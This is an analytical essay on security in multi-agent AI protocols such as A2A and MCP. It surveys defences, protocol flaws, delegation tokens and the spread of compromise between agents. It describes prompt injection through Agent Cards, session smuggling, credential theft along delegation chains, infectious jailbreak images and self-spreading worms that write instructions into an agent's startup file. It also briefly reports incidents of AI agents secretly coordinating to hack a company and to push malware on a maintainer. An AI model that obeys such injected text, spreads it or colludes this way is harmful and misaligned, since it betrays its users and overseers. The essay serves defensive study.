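CaMeL, the defence that separates planning from reading untrusted material, can protect an agent that asks a peer for information. If the wholesaler's reply included a request for rival suppliers' prices, that request could not add a step to the purchasing agent's plan.

CaMeL gives weaker protection to the agent that receives a task. According to *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026), CaMeL derives its security rules mainly from the user's request, which it assumes is harmless. In the peer attack with malware, the second agent's only request was the malicious command. If CaMeL took that command as the user's request, it would build its plan around the attack. CaMeL could still have stopped the attack one step earlier, by preventing the first agent from turning text in a document into a command. That helps a company that protects all its agents, but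 an agent called by another company can't tell whether the caller is protected.

Strict separation also makes it harder to do useful work with a peer. Zhang and Lu, who were promoting a competing defence, report that CaMeL completed none of the tasks in AgentDyn, a set of tests in which agents often have to follow legitimate instructions they find along the way. The same difficulty arises in A2A, because when the sales agent asks whether a substitute will do, the purchasing agent has to respond or the order fails.

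Their own method, ATrust, starts from the user's request and gradually accepts outside information that the task needs. With GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 37.80% to 4.37%. The tests cover instructions planted in outside data and assume that the user is honest, so they don't cover an agent whose task comes from a hostile peer. False error messages might also be difficult for ATrust, because they present the harmful step as necessary for the task.

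He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *To trust or not to trust*, designed a defence for messages between agents. They argue that agents treat all incoming messages equally, which is different from trusting other agents more than other sources. Their system scores every message for accuracy, logic, relevance, bias, clarity and quality of writing, using a language model's attention patterns, which reflect how strongly the model responds to each part of a text. It can block messages that score badly and record which agents often send them. But none of the six scores covers whether the sender has the authority to make a request, so an unauthorised request for the bicycle maker's supplier prices could pass all of them if it were clear, relevant and well written.

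Asking the model to judge the sender's authority is not a reliable defence. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) found that models could identify a claim of authority as forged and still make the tool call it demanded. Extra instructions in the prompt protected only some models, and attackers could get around them. In the first version of the malware experiment, three models likewise recognised the direct command as malicious and ran it anyway.

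Checks outside the model work the same way whoever sent the message. Lupinacci and colleagues propose a program that intercepts and analyses every tool call before it runs. Like the fixed limits on the purchasing agent's orders, this program could stop an oversized order. It would have more trouble stopping an order for 200 pairs of brake pads that is within the limits but that nobody at the company wanted. To do so, it would need information about who authorised the order, which may be lost when a message passes through several agents.

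## Does security survive a chain of delegating agents?

A2A doesn't require a task to include a record of who first authorised it. Each agent in a delegation chain logs in only to the next one, so the courier's agent can identify the wholesaler's sales agent but receives no information about the bicycle maker that placed the order. Lotfi and colleagues examined how an attacker could exploit such omissions without breaking any rule in the A2A specification.

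### Attacks that break no rule

Lotfi and colleagues, with the help of Claude models, broke the text of A2A version 1.0 into 929 statements, of which 283 described a state that an exchange can be in or a transition between states. After merging duplicates, they had a map of the whole protocol with 37 states and 76 transitions. They then used a model to search the map for missing checks, such as a step that gives a client access to data without a check on whose data it is.

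An attack counted only if it defeated a security goal in the specification and no rule at any level prevented it. Every party, including the attacker, also had to follow all the specification's requirements and recommendations and turn on every optional safeguard, such as signed Agent Cards. This excludes failures caused by a developer forgetting to turn on a safeguard.

Five runs produced 17 candidate vulnerabilities. An automated check rejected one, and three of the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, found one duplicate and rejected four because existing rules prevented them. Excluding the duplicate, the method's precision was 11 out of 15, or 73.3%, which doesn't measure how many flaws it missed. For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map, and all nine attacks it proposed failed the same checks.

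| Stage | Vulnerability | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Unverified skill claims | An agent advertises skills it doesn't have |
| Discovery | Weak rules for trusting signing keys | A card's signature is valid, but the client has no good reason to trust the key |
| Initiation | Context injection | One client adds a task to another client's conversation |
| Execution | Leakage after revocation | An open connection keeps delivering updates after a client loses its access |
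| Execution | No integrity check on partial results | Someone alters one piece of a result and the client can't tell |
| Execution | Badly timed permission checks | The situation changes between the check and the action |
| Execution | Unverified notification address | An agent sends updates to an address that nobody has confirmed |
| Interruption | Growing permissions | An agent gains more authority during a task than the task needs |
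| Interruption | Identity loss | Agents further down a chain can't tell who started it |
| Interruption | Circular delegation | Agents wait for one another in a circle |
| Interruption | No time limit | A paused task waits forever |

Lotfi and colleagues reported context injection and identity loss, which they consider the most severe attacks, to A2A's maintainers and proposed fixes. Its Technical Steering Committee has replied, and the researchers are working with it to change the specification. They also built machine-checked models of context injection, identity loss and unverified skill claims. In each model, the attack succeeded against A2A's existing protections and failed once the researchers added their fix. They have not yet reproduced the eleven attacks on running agents.

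These results show that a chain can be insecure even if every agent in it complies with A2A. But complying with A2A is a low standard, because an agent that lies about its skills or keeps a copy of someone's password may not break any of its rules. An agent's owner can also do more than the specification requires. The eleven flaws therefore don't show that securing each agent separately would fail. That depends on whether an owner could fix the flaws without help from the other owners.

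### A stranger in the conversation

A2A groups related tasks into a context, which has its own identifier and lets an agent remember its earlier exchanges with a client. Each task belongs to the client that created it, and the server must check that a client is allowed to see it. The specification has no equivalent rule for contexts.

Suppose the wholesaler's sales agent has spent a week negotiating with the bicycle maker, and a rival bicycle maker is also a customer. The rival logs in under its own name and sends a message starting a new task, but gives the identifier of the bicycle maker's conversation. The server confirms that the identifiers are consistent and creates the task. If the rival asks for a summary of the terms so far, the sales agent can answer from the bicycle maker's history. The rival can also add a false statement, such as that the buyer has accepted a price of €4.50,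 and the sales agent may rely on it the next time the bicycle maker writes.

Once the rival has learned the identifier, its attack needs nothing from the bicycle maker's agent. The sales agent would still reveal one customer's history to the other if two short scripts that send fixed messages replaced both customers' agents, so this failure passes the single-system test. The cause is missing access control, which the wholesaler can fix alone by recording who opened each conversation and refusing access to anyone else, as Lotfi and colleagues propose. The bicycle maker has to trust the wholesaler to do this, as it would any supplier that keeps customer records on a computer.

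MCP now has almost the same flaw. Its July 2026 revision came with an extension called Tasks, which lets a server start a long job and give the client an identifier for collecting the result later. Mindgard's *Zero Auth != Zero Trust* (2026), an analysis by a company that tests the security of AI systems, found no requirement in the extension for the server to check who is asking. Anyone with the identifier could read the result, add input to the job or cancel it.

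The design proposal for Tasks contained such a requirement, but it never reached the published text. The project's test suite listed the requirement and marked it as untestable, because nobody can tell from the messages alone whether a server has checked. Mindgard thinks the omission was accidental and has reported it to the maintainers. An MCP server can be an ordinary program with no language model, so this kind of flaw can occur without agents talking to each other.

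### A key for an unknown agent

Identity loss is harder to classify. An early specification from the A2A Project left it to clients to obtain passwords and keys by some route outside the protocol. Version 1.0 lets an agent pause a task and ask for authorization. In a chain, the attack that Lotfi and colleagues describe could run as follows:

1. An employee tells the purchasing agent to order brake pads and arrange their delivery.
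2. The purchasing agent logs in to the sales agent as itself and passes on the task. The employee's identity goes no further.
3. The sales agent, which an attacker controls, delegates the delivery to the courier's agent.
4. The courier's agent needs a key to the bicycle maker's warehouse booking system, so it marks its task as needing authorization.
5. The request travels back through the sales agent to the purchasing agent, which shows it to the employee. Nothing in it identifies the courier's agent.
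6. The employee obtains a key from the booking system, which doesn't know who will use it either. The key travels down the chain, and the sales agent keeps a copy.

The attacker can then use the key as long as it is valid. The courier's agent has done nothing wrong, and the employee has approved what looked like a request from the company's own software.

Like many confused deputy attacks, this one involves more parties than a simple injection. MCP's own example has a malicious client, a proxy server, a user and an outside service. Here the purchasing agent is the deputy, because it uses its standing with the employee to obtain a key for someone it can't identify. No part of the trick depends on a language model, so a chain of ordinary programs that forwarded login requests in this way would have the same weakness.

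The theft doesn't need the courier. If a script replaced the sales agent and answered every order with a demand for the booking system's key, the purchasing agent would still pass the demand to the employee. A single agent could therefore fail in this way, which is the same result the single-system test had for context injection.

The difference lies in the defence. In an honest chain, a courier may really need the key, so a purchasing agent that refused all such requests would also stop legitimate deliveries. If its booking system allows, the bicycle maker could greatly limit the harm by issuing a key that books a single delivery slot and then expires. It could also send the key straight to the courier, but only the sales agent can say who the courier is, and the sales agent may be lying. To tell a real request from a false one, the bicycle maker needs evidence from other companies in a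 form it can check. Connecting the agents hasn't created a new kind of failure here, but it has left no single owner able to fix the problem completely.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls the wider difficulty the transitive delegation problem. An orchestrator summarises a user's request and gives part of it to a sub-agent, which calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The credential is valid, but nobody can connect the action to what the user allowed.

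### Tokens that carry the whole chain

Lotfi and colleagues propose that every authorization request carry a signed record of who started the task and which agents have handled it. The booking system could then issue a key that works only with a secret held by the courier's agent, so the sales agent couldn't use its copy.

Several research groups have designed tokens for this purpose. A delegation token is a signed statement that one party may do certain things on another's behalf. *SentinelAgent* (2026) defines a chain of them, τ₀, τ₁, …, τₙ, by three conditions:

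- The source of τ₀ is a human user.
- The recipient of each token is the source of the next one.
- Each token after the first contains a hash of the one before it. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, so a change to an earlier token becomes visible.

These conditions show where authority came from, but they don't stop it from growing as agents delegate it. A further condition, called attenuation, requires each agent to pass on no more authority than it received. If σᵢ is the set of actions that token τᵢ permits, then σᵢ₊₁ ⊆ σᵢ at every step. In *AgentCap* (2026), the software treats a token that permits more than its parent as malformed. To verify a chain, it works back from the last token to the first, checking that each is validly signed, permits no more than its parent and hasn't been revoked.

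For example, the employee might let the purchasing agent spend €1,000 and book deliveries. The purchasing agent then lets the sales agent arrange one delivery this week, and the sales agent lets the courier's agent book one slot on Friday. If the sales agent tried to add the right to read stock levels, the booking system would reject the token, because the purchasing agent never gave the sales agent that right.

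The overhead appears small. *AIP* (2026), which proposes tokens for both MCP and A2A, reports that each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes and that checks took 0.086% of total time in a test with working agents. The system rejected all 600 attacks that its designers tried.

Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska (2026) show in *Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* that a chain's security depends on exactly what the software checks. They built an A2A chain that passed a medical reimbursement request from a client program to a patient's agent, then a hospital's agent and finally an insurer's. Each request had its own signature, and a separate record carried the authority from earlier in the chain. Their software rejected 14 of 15 attacks, including forged senders, altered amounts and repeated requests. In the attack it accepted, the researchers expanded the authority passed from the patient's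 agent to the hospital's agent to include permission to approve the reimbursement. The software missed this because it checked the order of the agents but not whether their permissions had grown.

In a second experiment, the hospital's agent shared a secret key with all the agents that created or checked the record of authority, so it could write a new record that looked genuine. It raised the maximum payment from €120 to €9,000, and the request passed every check the insurer's agent made. A shared key proves that some member of the group wrote the record, but not which one. Donno and colleagues suggest keeping the original party's signature throughout the chain, or using tokens whose permissions holders can reduce but not expand. The second idea dates back at least to macaroons, a token design published in 2014.

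The experiment used a fixed chain that all four parties knew in advance. A2A lets agents find other agents to work with during a task, and agents that have not worked together before may not share a token format. *AI Identity* (2026) found no production-ready standard that lets every service in a chain trace authority back to a person. Services also lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If the bicycle maker writes "book delivery" and the courier writes "manage logistics", no program can reliably decide whether the second permission is narrower than the first.

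OAuth's token exchange feature, which dates from 2020, solves part of this problem because it can list the parties that have acted in a chain. But according to *Bounded Agents* (2026), it doesn't calculate a narrower permission at each step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* finds agreement among newer proposals on preserving the chain, narrowing authority, tying it to one task and keeping evidence for auditors, but warns that this agreement comes from a few early sources.

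Tokens also don't prevent some failures. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks a team of agents to summarise the liabilities of a company for sale. One agent retrieves documents and another combines them. The retrieval agent may have permission to read each document while nobody has permission to combine them. The system may also lack access to a restricted memo about a major liability and still present its summary as complete. Checking permissions at each step would not catch either mistake.

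A record of the whole chain also conflicts with opaque execution. The wholesaler might not want the bicycle maker to know which courier or how many subcontractors it uses. *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski, 2026) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing the data behind it. The sales agent might prove that it had kept to a spending limit without showing its accounts. The proposed architecture also relies on short-lived credentials for single tasks and a shared ledger for cancelling them, so companies would have to agree on much more than a message format.

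Chain tokens could therefore prevent the credential theft if the agents and the services they call all enforce them. This is a familiar kind of security fix, which supports the security view, but no company can put it in place alone.

### What an Agent Card proves

The third attack that Lotfi and colleagues describe in detail works without a chain of delegating agents. Suppose the purchasing agent needs another agent to prepare customs forms for imported brake pads. An attacker publishes a card that lists this skill. The purchasing agent chooses the attacker's agent, logs in and sends the supplier's contract. The attacker's agent copies the contract and returns forms with invented product codes, and the task ends as "completed" without an error.

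Signing agent cards doesn't help here, despite the Agentic AI Foundation's warning to developers that "an unsigned agent card is a suggestion", because the attacker can sign its own card and still lie about its skills.

An attacker can also use a card to manipulate the model that reads it. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle*, a post by a tester on the security company's SpiderLabs team, describes a trial with four dummy agents: one repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies and one was hostile. The hostile agent's card contained a claim that the agent could do everything well and an instruction to always pick it. When the tester asked for the value of one pound in dollars, the model identified the currency agent as the natural choice but selected the hostile one.

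The tester asked one model a single question, with all four agents on the same computer. The tester had also put the hostile agent on the model's list, whereas a real attacker would first have to take over a listed agent or add a new one. The trial shows the attack is possible but can't show how often it works. Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a related attack in which instructions in a card lead the model to send a user's data to the attacker.

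LevelBlue calls its attack indirect prompt injection, and the single-system test supports this label, since a web directory of customs services could contain the same false claim or the same instruction to always choose one entry. The bicycle maker can protect itself by letting its agent use only suppliers that a person has approved, and by having ordinary code compare each card with the approved list. Its agent could then no longer find new partners automatically, which is one reason to use A2A.

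Keeping that freedom requires someone independent to vouch for an agent's skills. Lotfi and colleagues propose that clients require a third party's signature before they delegate a sensitive task, and decide in advance which third parties they trust. DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* describes an A2A extension that works similarly. During a task, an agent can ask its counterpart for credentials that an outside body has signed, such as proof of a professional qualification.

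A certificate can't guarantee what an agent will do with the next contract it receives. Special hardware can come closer to a guarantee by producing signed evidence of which software is running, but Forough and colleagues list combining such evidence across a chain of agents as an open problem. Even complete evidence wouldn't show that the software's model will behave well. People face the same problem when they hire a customs broker, and they manage it with licences, references and contracts.

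### Hostile agents in working systems

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested what a malicious agent can do after a client has chosen it. In October 2025, it published an attack it named agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent receives an ordinary request and slips its own requests into the conversation that follows.

The researchers connected a financial assistant to a hostile research assistant through A2A. In the first demonstration, a user asked for news about the AI market. Before answering, the research assistant asked harmless-looking questions, and the financial assistant gradually revealed its instructions, its tools and the user's earlier conversation. In the second, the research assistant persuaded the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not ordered. A normal chat window would have shown the user only the news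 summary.

Both demonstrations assume the victim has already connected to the hostile agent, and the second also assumes the attacker knows which tools the victim has. Unit 42 had not seen the attack in real use. It says the attack reveals no vulnerability in A2A itself, since the attack could affect any protocol that supports long conversations between agents that trust each other.

An instruction on a web page could probably have caused the share purchase too. The leak is more likely to be something new, because the hostile agent could adapt each question to the last answer. Unit 42 didn't test a web page or a prepared list of questions for comparison, so it's unclear how much adapting helped. In either case, the financial assistant's owner could prevent the worst harm without anyone else's help. Unit 42 mainly recommends that a person confirm every sensitive action through a separate channel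 that the model can't influence. That would stop the purchase, but stopping the leak would also require checking what the assistant sends out.

In *A2ASECBENCH*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader set of attacks on a system they built from the A2A project's official sample code. The system had versions for travel, healthcare and finance. In each, a host agent passed users' requests to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers repeated four of the attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a program that screens messages, placed between the user and the system.

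| Attack | What the attacker does | Success rate | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card spoofing | Publishes near copies of a genuine Agent Card | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Hides a function behind an honest-looking card | 100% | Not tested |
| Task flooding | Starts many tasks and never supplies the input they need | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | Makes agents pass work around in a circle | 100% | 66–73% |
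| Request forgery | Gives an agent a link to a private internal address | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script injection | Hides code in a document meant for a user's browser | 100% | 91–94% |

The high success rates partly reflect how Li and colleagues defined success. They counted script injection as successful once a document containing a test marker reached the client, whether or not a browser ran the code. They counted capability cloaking as successful if the system failed to notice the hidden function, and the sample code had no way to notice it. Cloaking still caused measurable harm. In healthcare, for instance, the system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.872 to 0.595.

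In the card-spoofing test, several models had to pick the one genuine card from a set of eleven. They failed 82% to 83% of the time, only slightly better than the 91% or so expected from random guessing, because the false cards differed only subtly from the real one. A signature from a domain that the client already trusts would help much more than a better model.

Li and colleagues compare three of the attacks with older ones. Task flooding resembles an attack that ties up a web server with half-finished connections. Request forgery is the flaw already known from MCP servers, and script injection corresponds to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to send harmful code to its visitors. In the last two attacks, the host agent passes the dangerous material from one side to the other, and the researchers call it a confused deputy. They recommend instructing the host to reject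 internal links and remove scripts. The agent that opens the link can also refuse internal addresses in ordinary code, and the user's software can block scripts, so each owner has a defence that doesn't depend on the host.

Cycle overflow is the strongest candidate for a failure of the group. In the test, the host could have counted the steps and stopped. But if a task goes from the wholesaler to a courier, then to a warehouse and back to the wholesaler, each company may see only its neighbours, and nobody sees the circle. This is the circular delegation that Lotfi and colleagues found in the specification. Each owner can still set a deadline or a spending limit for its own agent, and the circle breaks if one agent stops, though some work is wasted before then.

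### What changes when one host controls the connections

The same dangers appear in threat lists for both protocols. In Unit 42's comparison, hostile instructions can appear in MCP tool descriptions or A2A Agent Cards, and a trusted MCP server or A2A agent can turn malicious. Both protocols are also vulnerable to look-alike names and to inputs that trick a model into sending private data.

Unit 42 argues that session smuggling isn't possible in MCP because MCP servers generally keep no history and use no AI model. Typical servers do work this way, but a hostile one could use a model and continue earlier work, which would let it adapt its answers too.

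*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two smaller protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP), and identifies twelve protocol-level risks. Its experiment examines an MCP application that connects to several servers. MCP doesn't require a check that each tool comes from the intended server, so the application may run a tool from the wrong one. This failure comes from combining parts that may each be acceptable alone. The application manages all the connections, so it can prevent the failure by recording which server supplied each tool.

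*Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* by Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) is less direct evidence about A2A, because the researchers assessed A2A from earlier publications and ran their own tests on two other protocols, CORAL and ACP. ACP, the IBM protocol that has merged into A2A, made message signatures optional, and in the tests attackers could tamper with unsigned messages. A2A likewise makes signatures on Agent Cards optional. Lotfi and colleagues assumed that every optional protection was on, so the eleven flaws they found are in addition to this problem.

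MCP has an advantage over an A2A chain that crosses several companies, because the host's owner can check all of its connections for dangerous combinations. But the owner can't see what happens beyond each server. If the wholesaler's "request_quote" tool requests a delivery price from a courier before it responds, the bicycle maker sees only one tool call, and the courier knows no more about who started the request than it would in A2A.

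## Does harm spread in ways that testing one agent cannot predict?

A single false stock figure can disrupt the bicycle maker, the wholesaler and the courier. Harm can spread like this through two mechanisms. In compounding, which can affect even a lone agent, small chances of error accumulate over the steps of a task. In contagion, which needs a network, each agent that fails causes others to fail, and those agents pass the failure on.

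### Errors that accumulate

Suppose an order for brake pads takes 20 steps, and each step goes right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole order goes right about 67% of the time (0.98²⁰), so about one order in three fails. This failure rate is the same whether one agent takes all 20 steps or 20 agents take one each. A tester can predict it from the number of steps and the error rate per step.

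Splitting a job among agents that work separately multiplies the chance of failure by at most the number of agents. A theorem in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) covers n agents that each do one part of a job, with a final program that combines the parts without checking them. If each part fails independently with probability q, the job fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, which is never more than n × q. Three agents that each fail 2% of the time produce a bad result 5.9% of the time, just under three times the rate for one agent.

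Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) seem to report a much larger effect in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, software repair and planning in Minecraft. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with the same tools and total computing budget.

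| Structure | How the agents work | Error amplification in the work records | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | Alone | 1.0 | 53.4% |
| Independent | Separately; a program joins their answers | 17.2 | 63.0% |
| Decentralized | They debate with one another | 7.8 | 52.3% |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs them, and they also talk directly | 5.1 | 54.8% |
| Centralized | An orchestrator checks and combines their work | 4.4 | 53.7% |

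The figure of 17.2 is an estimate, based on records of the agents' work, of the extra computation that coordination failures caused. It can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often, because single agents already failed more than half the tasks. Independent teams failed about 1.2 times as many tasks as single agents, and the other teams failed about as many as single agents. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on performance.

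The independent agents also exchanged no messages, so they could not have passed mistakes to one another. They failed more often because nobody compared their answers. Agents that did communicate sometimes made errors that a lone agent can't, such as misreading another agent's message or disagreeing about which agent should do what. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in centralized teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones. The type of task mattered more than these error rates. Centralized teams scored 80.8% higher than single agents on financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, and 50.3% lower on Minecraft planning, where each step depends on the one before.

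### The threshold for contagion

Whether harm spreads between agents depends on how many others each compromised agent compromises before it recovers. Suppose each compromised agent contacts k others per period, each contact succeeds with probability p, and a compromised agent has a chance r of recovering in each period. The agent then stays compromised for 1/r periods on average and compromises about kp/r others in that time. The harm spreads if kp/r is greater than 1, because each generation of compromised agents is then larger than the last, and it dies out if kp/r is less than 1.

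Suppose each contact has a 5% chance of compromising another agent (p = 0.05) and a compromised agent has a 20% chance of recovering each period (r = 0.2), so it stays compromised for five periods on average. In that time it compromises an average of 0.5 others if it makes two contacts per period, and 2.5 if it makes ten. With k contacts per period, the number of compromised agents initially changes by a factor of 1 + kp − r each period, which is 0.9 for two contacts and 1.3 for ten. After 20 periods, one compromised agent has become about 190 on average with ten contacts per period, while with two the compromise has almost certainly died out.

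The agents in both networks are equally vulnerable. A tester who sent a thousand malicious messages to any one of them would find that about fifty worked, but could not tell from this which network was in danger. Each infection passes the single-system test because a web page could also compromise the agent, but the growth in infections does not pass because web pages in place of the other agents would not forward the message.

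This calculation assumes that all agents are alike, that they meet at random, that contacts succeed independently and that the rates never change. It also assumes that nearly every agent contacted is still uncompromised, which stops being true as an outbreak grows. The threshold describes averages, so an outbreak above it can still end early by chance. Outbreaks below the threshold also do some damage. At kp/r = 0.5, a single compromised agent leads to an average total of two compromised agents, including itself.

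In real networks, some agents have more contacts than others. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) extends the threshold to networks of any shape by replacing k with ρ(A), the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which agents are connected. If every agent has k contacts, ρ(A) equals k. But suppose 100 shop agents all deal with one marketplace agent and never with each other. The average agent has about two contacts, while ρ(A) is √100 = 10. With the same p and r as before, using the average would lead us to predict that an outbreak dies out. Using ρ(A) gives 2.5, so the outbreak grows, because the marketplace agent can pass it to all the shop agents.

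The same study fitted this kind of model to teams of language-model agents arranged as a star, a chain and a mesh. The predicted curves mostly fell within the uncertainty of the measurements. The teams spread mistakes without any malicious instructions, so an honest error can also be contagious if agents adopt and repeat it.

The bicycle maker can measure how often its purchasing agent acts on a malicious message and count that agent's contacts. But it can't calculate ρ(A) for the network it has joined, because opaque execution hides which agents the wholesaler's agent talks to.

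### Infectious images and self-copying text

The best-known demonstration of contagion, *Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), used models that are now old. It simulated agents that ran on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads text and images. Each agent had a small album of images. In every round, the researchers paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair picked an image from its album, wrote a question about it and sent both to its partner, which answered and kept the image.

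The attack was an image with changes too small for people to notice. The researchers calculated these changes so that an agent would pick the image whatever it planned to discuss, then ask its partner a harmful question. They also designed the changes to make the partner give a harmful answer. The partner kept the image, so it would send the image on in later rounds. An attack that makes a model break its safety rules is called a jailbreak, and one that spreads between agents like this is an infectious jailbreak.

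In a group of 256 agents, one such image infected nearly all within about 24 rounds. An attacker who jailbroke one agent per round by ordinary means would have reached about an eighth of them after 32 rounds. In the largest simulation, with a million agents, infection was almost complete after 27 to 31 rounds, but the researchers had placed the image in 1,024 albums at the start to save computing time. According to their formula, starting from one agent would have taken about 14 more rounds under ideal conditions, because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents.

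The threshold Gu and colleagues derived is the same as kp/r > 1. Only the agent asking the question can infect its partner, and each agent asks in half of the rounds, so k is one half. If recovered agents can be infected again, the share of infected agents in an outbreak settles at 1 − r/(kp). In the earlier example with ten contacts, that would be 60%.

In these experiments, an agent recovers when newer images push the infectious one out of its album, so smaller albums slowed the spread without making any model better at resisting the image. After 16 rounds of one version of the attack, 78% of agents were behaving harmfully when albums held ten images, compared with 54% when they held two.

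In the same simulation, ordinary text instructions to spread harmful content infected no agents. But other researchers showed in 2024 that text could also copy itself between agents. They wrote prompts instructing each agent to pass the prompt on, and these spread even when agents did not share all their messages. Another early example, Morris II, used emails that made AI assistants forward the malicious text to new recipients.

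### Worms on newer agents

Morris II stopped affecting an assistant once the assistant was no longer reading the poisoned email. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *AgentWorm*, built a worm that persists. They tested it on an isolated private network against OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations. The worm gets an agent to write malicious instructions into the file it reads at every startup. From then on, the agent runs the attacker's commands each time it restarts and tries to infect every agent it meets in a shared chat.

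The researchers ran 2,250 trials with five models and three routes of infection, and 63% succeeded. An infected agent could make several attempts and send persuasive follow-ups, so 63% is not the chance that a single message works. The most effective route, at 82%, was a malicious add-on in OpenClaw's public marketplace, which the infected agent recommended to others. None of the five models reliably refused it.

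The worm travelled through up to five agents in a row. It faded mainly when models had to copy its text, because they changed the wording slightly each time and eventually lost part of the instructions. A worm that spreads through a link to its text avoids this problem. If the worm also survives restarts, infected agents almost never recover until somebody cleans the infected file, so even a low chance of infection per contact could keep it spreading.

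The worm infected no agents when Zhang and colleagues turned on OpenClaw's sandbox, an ordinary security control. None of the public OpenClaw configurations they examined had enabled the controls that would break the cycle of infection. This strongly supports the security view, since each owner could have protected their own agent with an existing setting.

Tighter permissions do not always stop a worm from spreading. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) tested worms that cross between different agent frameworks and found that even restrictive permissions left one framework partly vulnerable, because the worm used only actions the agent was allowed to take. Permission to read and send messages already provides most of the access a worm requires. In another test, an agent with few abilities passed the worm to one with more through a shared messaging channel.

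Microsoft's *Red-teaming a network of agents* describes attacks on a more realistic system, an internal platform with more than 100 agents that had been running for weeks. The agents used several OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 generation, and each acted for a person. They could post on a forum, send private messages, trade and pay one another. One attack began with a single message describing a game in which the receiving agent had to look up its user's private wallet data, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the instructions to it.

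All six agents in the test group obeyed. The message then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than twelve minutes, until the platform's preset limits on actions stopped the agents. The attack used more than 100 language model calls, which the victims' principals would have had to pay for. Six agents are too few to estimate a rate of spread.

In a different attack, the researchers manipulated one agent into posting a false claim that another agent was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few others to support it. The thread grew to 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of the agents invented evidence. One agent that called it a witch hunt received more downvotes than upvotes.

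The simple threshold fits this case poorly because it assumes p is fixed. An agent that would ignore one accusation may accept it after forty others have repeated it, so p rises as the claim spreads. A tester could show a single agent a prepared thread with forty accusers, but would first need to know that forty agents would join in. Of these experiments, this one is the best evidence that testing agents one at a time can miss something.

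Microsoft goes too far in saying that none of its attacks can be reproduced by testing agents in isolation. In one attack, three fake accounts asked an agent for private information and vouched for each other. Three simple scripts could send the same messages to an agent tested alone.

Caution also spread on the platform. One agent wrote a manifesto about privacy that became a top post, and others later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Some new agents adopted these habits before anyone attacked them. Testing the same agents before they joined would have made them look more vulnerable than they became.

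### Many agents, one model

Agents can also fail together without communicating. Suppose the purchasing agents of 1,000 companies read the same confusing price list, and each has a 2% chance of misreading it. If their mistakes are independent, about 20 agents get it wrong. If they all run on the same model and react in the same way, there is a 98% chance that none gets it wrong and a 2% chance that all 1,000 do. The average number of errors is 20 in both cases, but a wholesaler could handle 20 bad orders far more easily than 1,000 at once.

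Shared mistakes also weaken the usual remedy of taking a vote among several agents. Three independent agents with a 2% error rate produce a wrong majority about 0.12% of the time. Three agents that always make the same mistakes are wrong 2% of the time, so the vote adds nothing. Real agents fall between these extremes, since even copies of one model have different instructions and histories.

Will Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, sees a similar danger in deliberate misbehaviour. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses a group of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company, and a group of Anthropic agents that coordinated while pressing the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malware. One lesson Anderson draws is that misalignment that develops during a task might appear in many copies of a model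 at once. A few incidents can't show how strongly misalignment is correlated across copies.

Using different models protects agents less than one might expect. Gu and colleagues ran half of their agents on LLaVA-1.5 and half on InstructBLIP, and designed the image to work on both. It infected almost all the agents in each half. Mixing models can also lower performance. Kim and colleagues tested only 13 mixed teams. The centralized ones scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model, though the ones that debated did slightly better.

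Correlated failure is still easier than contagion to study one agent at a time. If all 1,000 agents really behave alike, a tester who finds the flaw in one has found it in all of them, and the model's developer can fix it once. The tester also has to know how many other companies use the same model for the same job.

### How low the success rate must be

A supporter of the security view can reply to the threshold argument that contagion by prompt injection requires p to be above zero. If every agent ignored injected instructions, an attacker could not start an outbreak, however many contacts the agents had. On this view, the network only multiplies a flaw in single agents, and the solution is to fix that flaw.

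The reply is right about the cause, and the threshold makes the task look easier, because p only has to stay below r/k rather than reach zero. The next table gives that limit for a few cases.

| Chance of recovery per period | 10 contacts per period | 100 contacts per period |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A filter that stops 95% of attacks, Willison's example of how little such filters guarantee, leaves p at 5%, which exceeds all of these limits. ATrust, the defence that gradually accepts outside information, allowed 4.37% of attacks in one set of tests, which would also be too many. Both comparisons are rough because a worm's p is lower than the success rate of a simple injection. The worm must persuade the agent to obey, survive the agent's rewording and reach a new victim.

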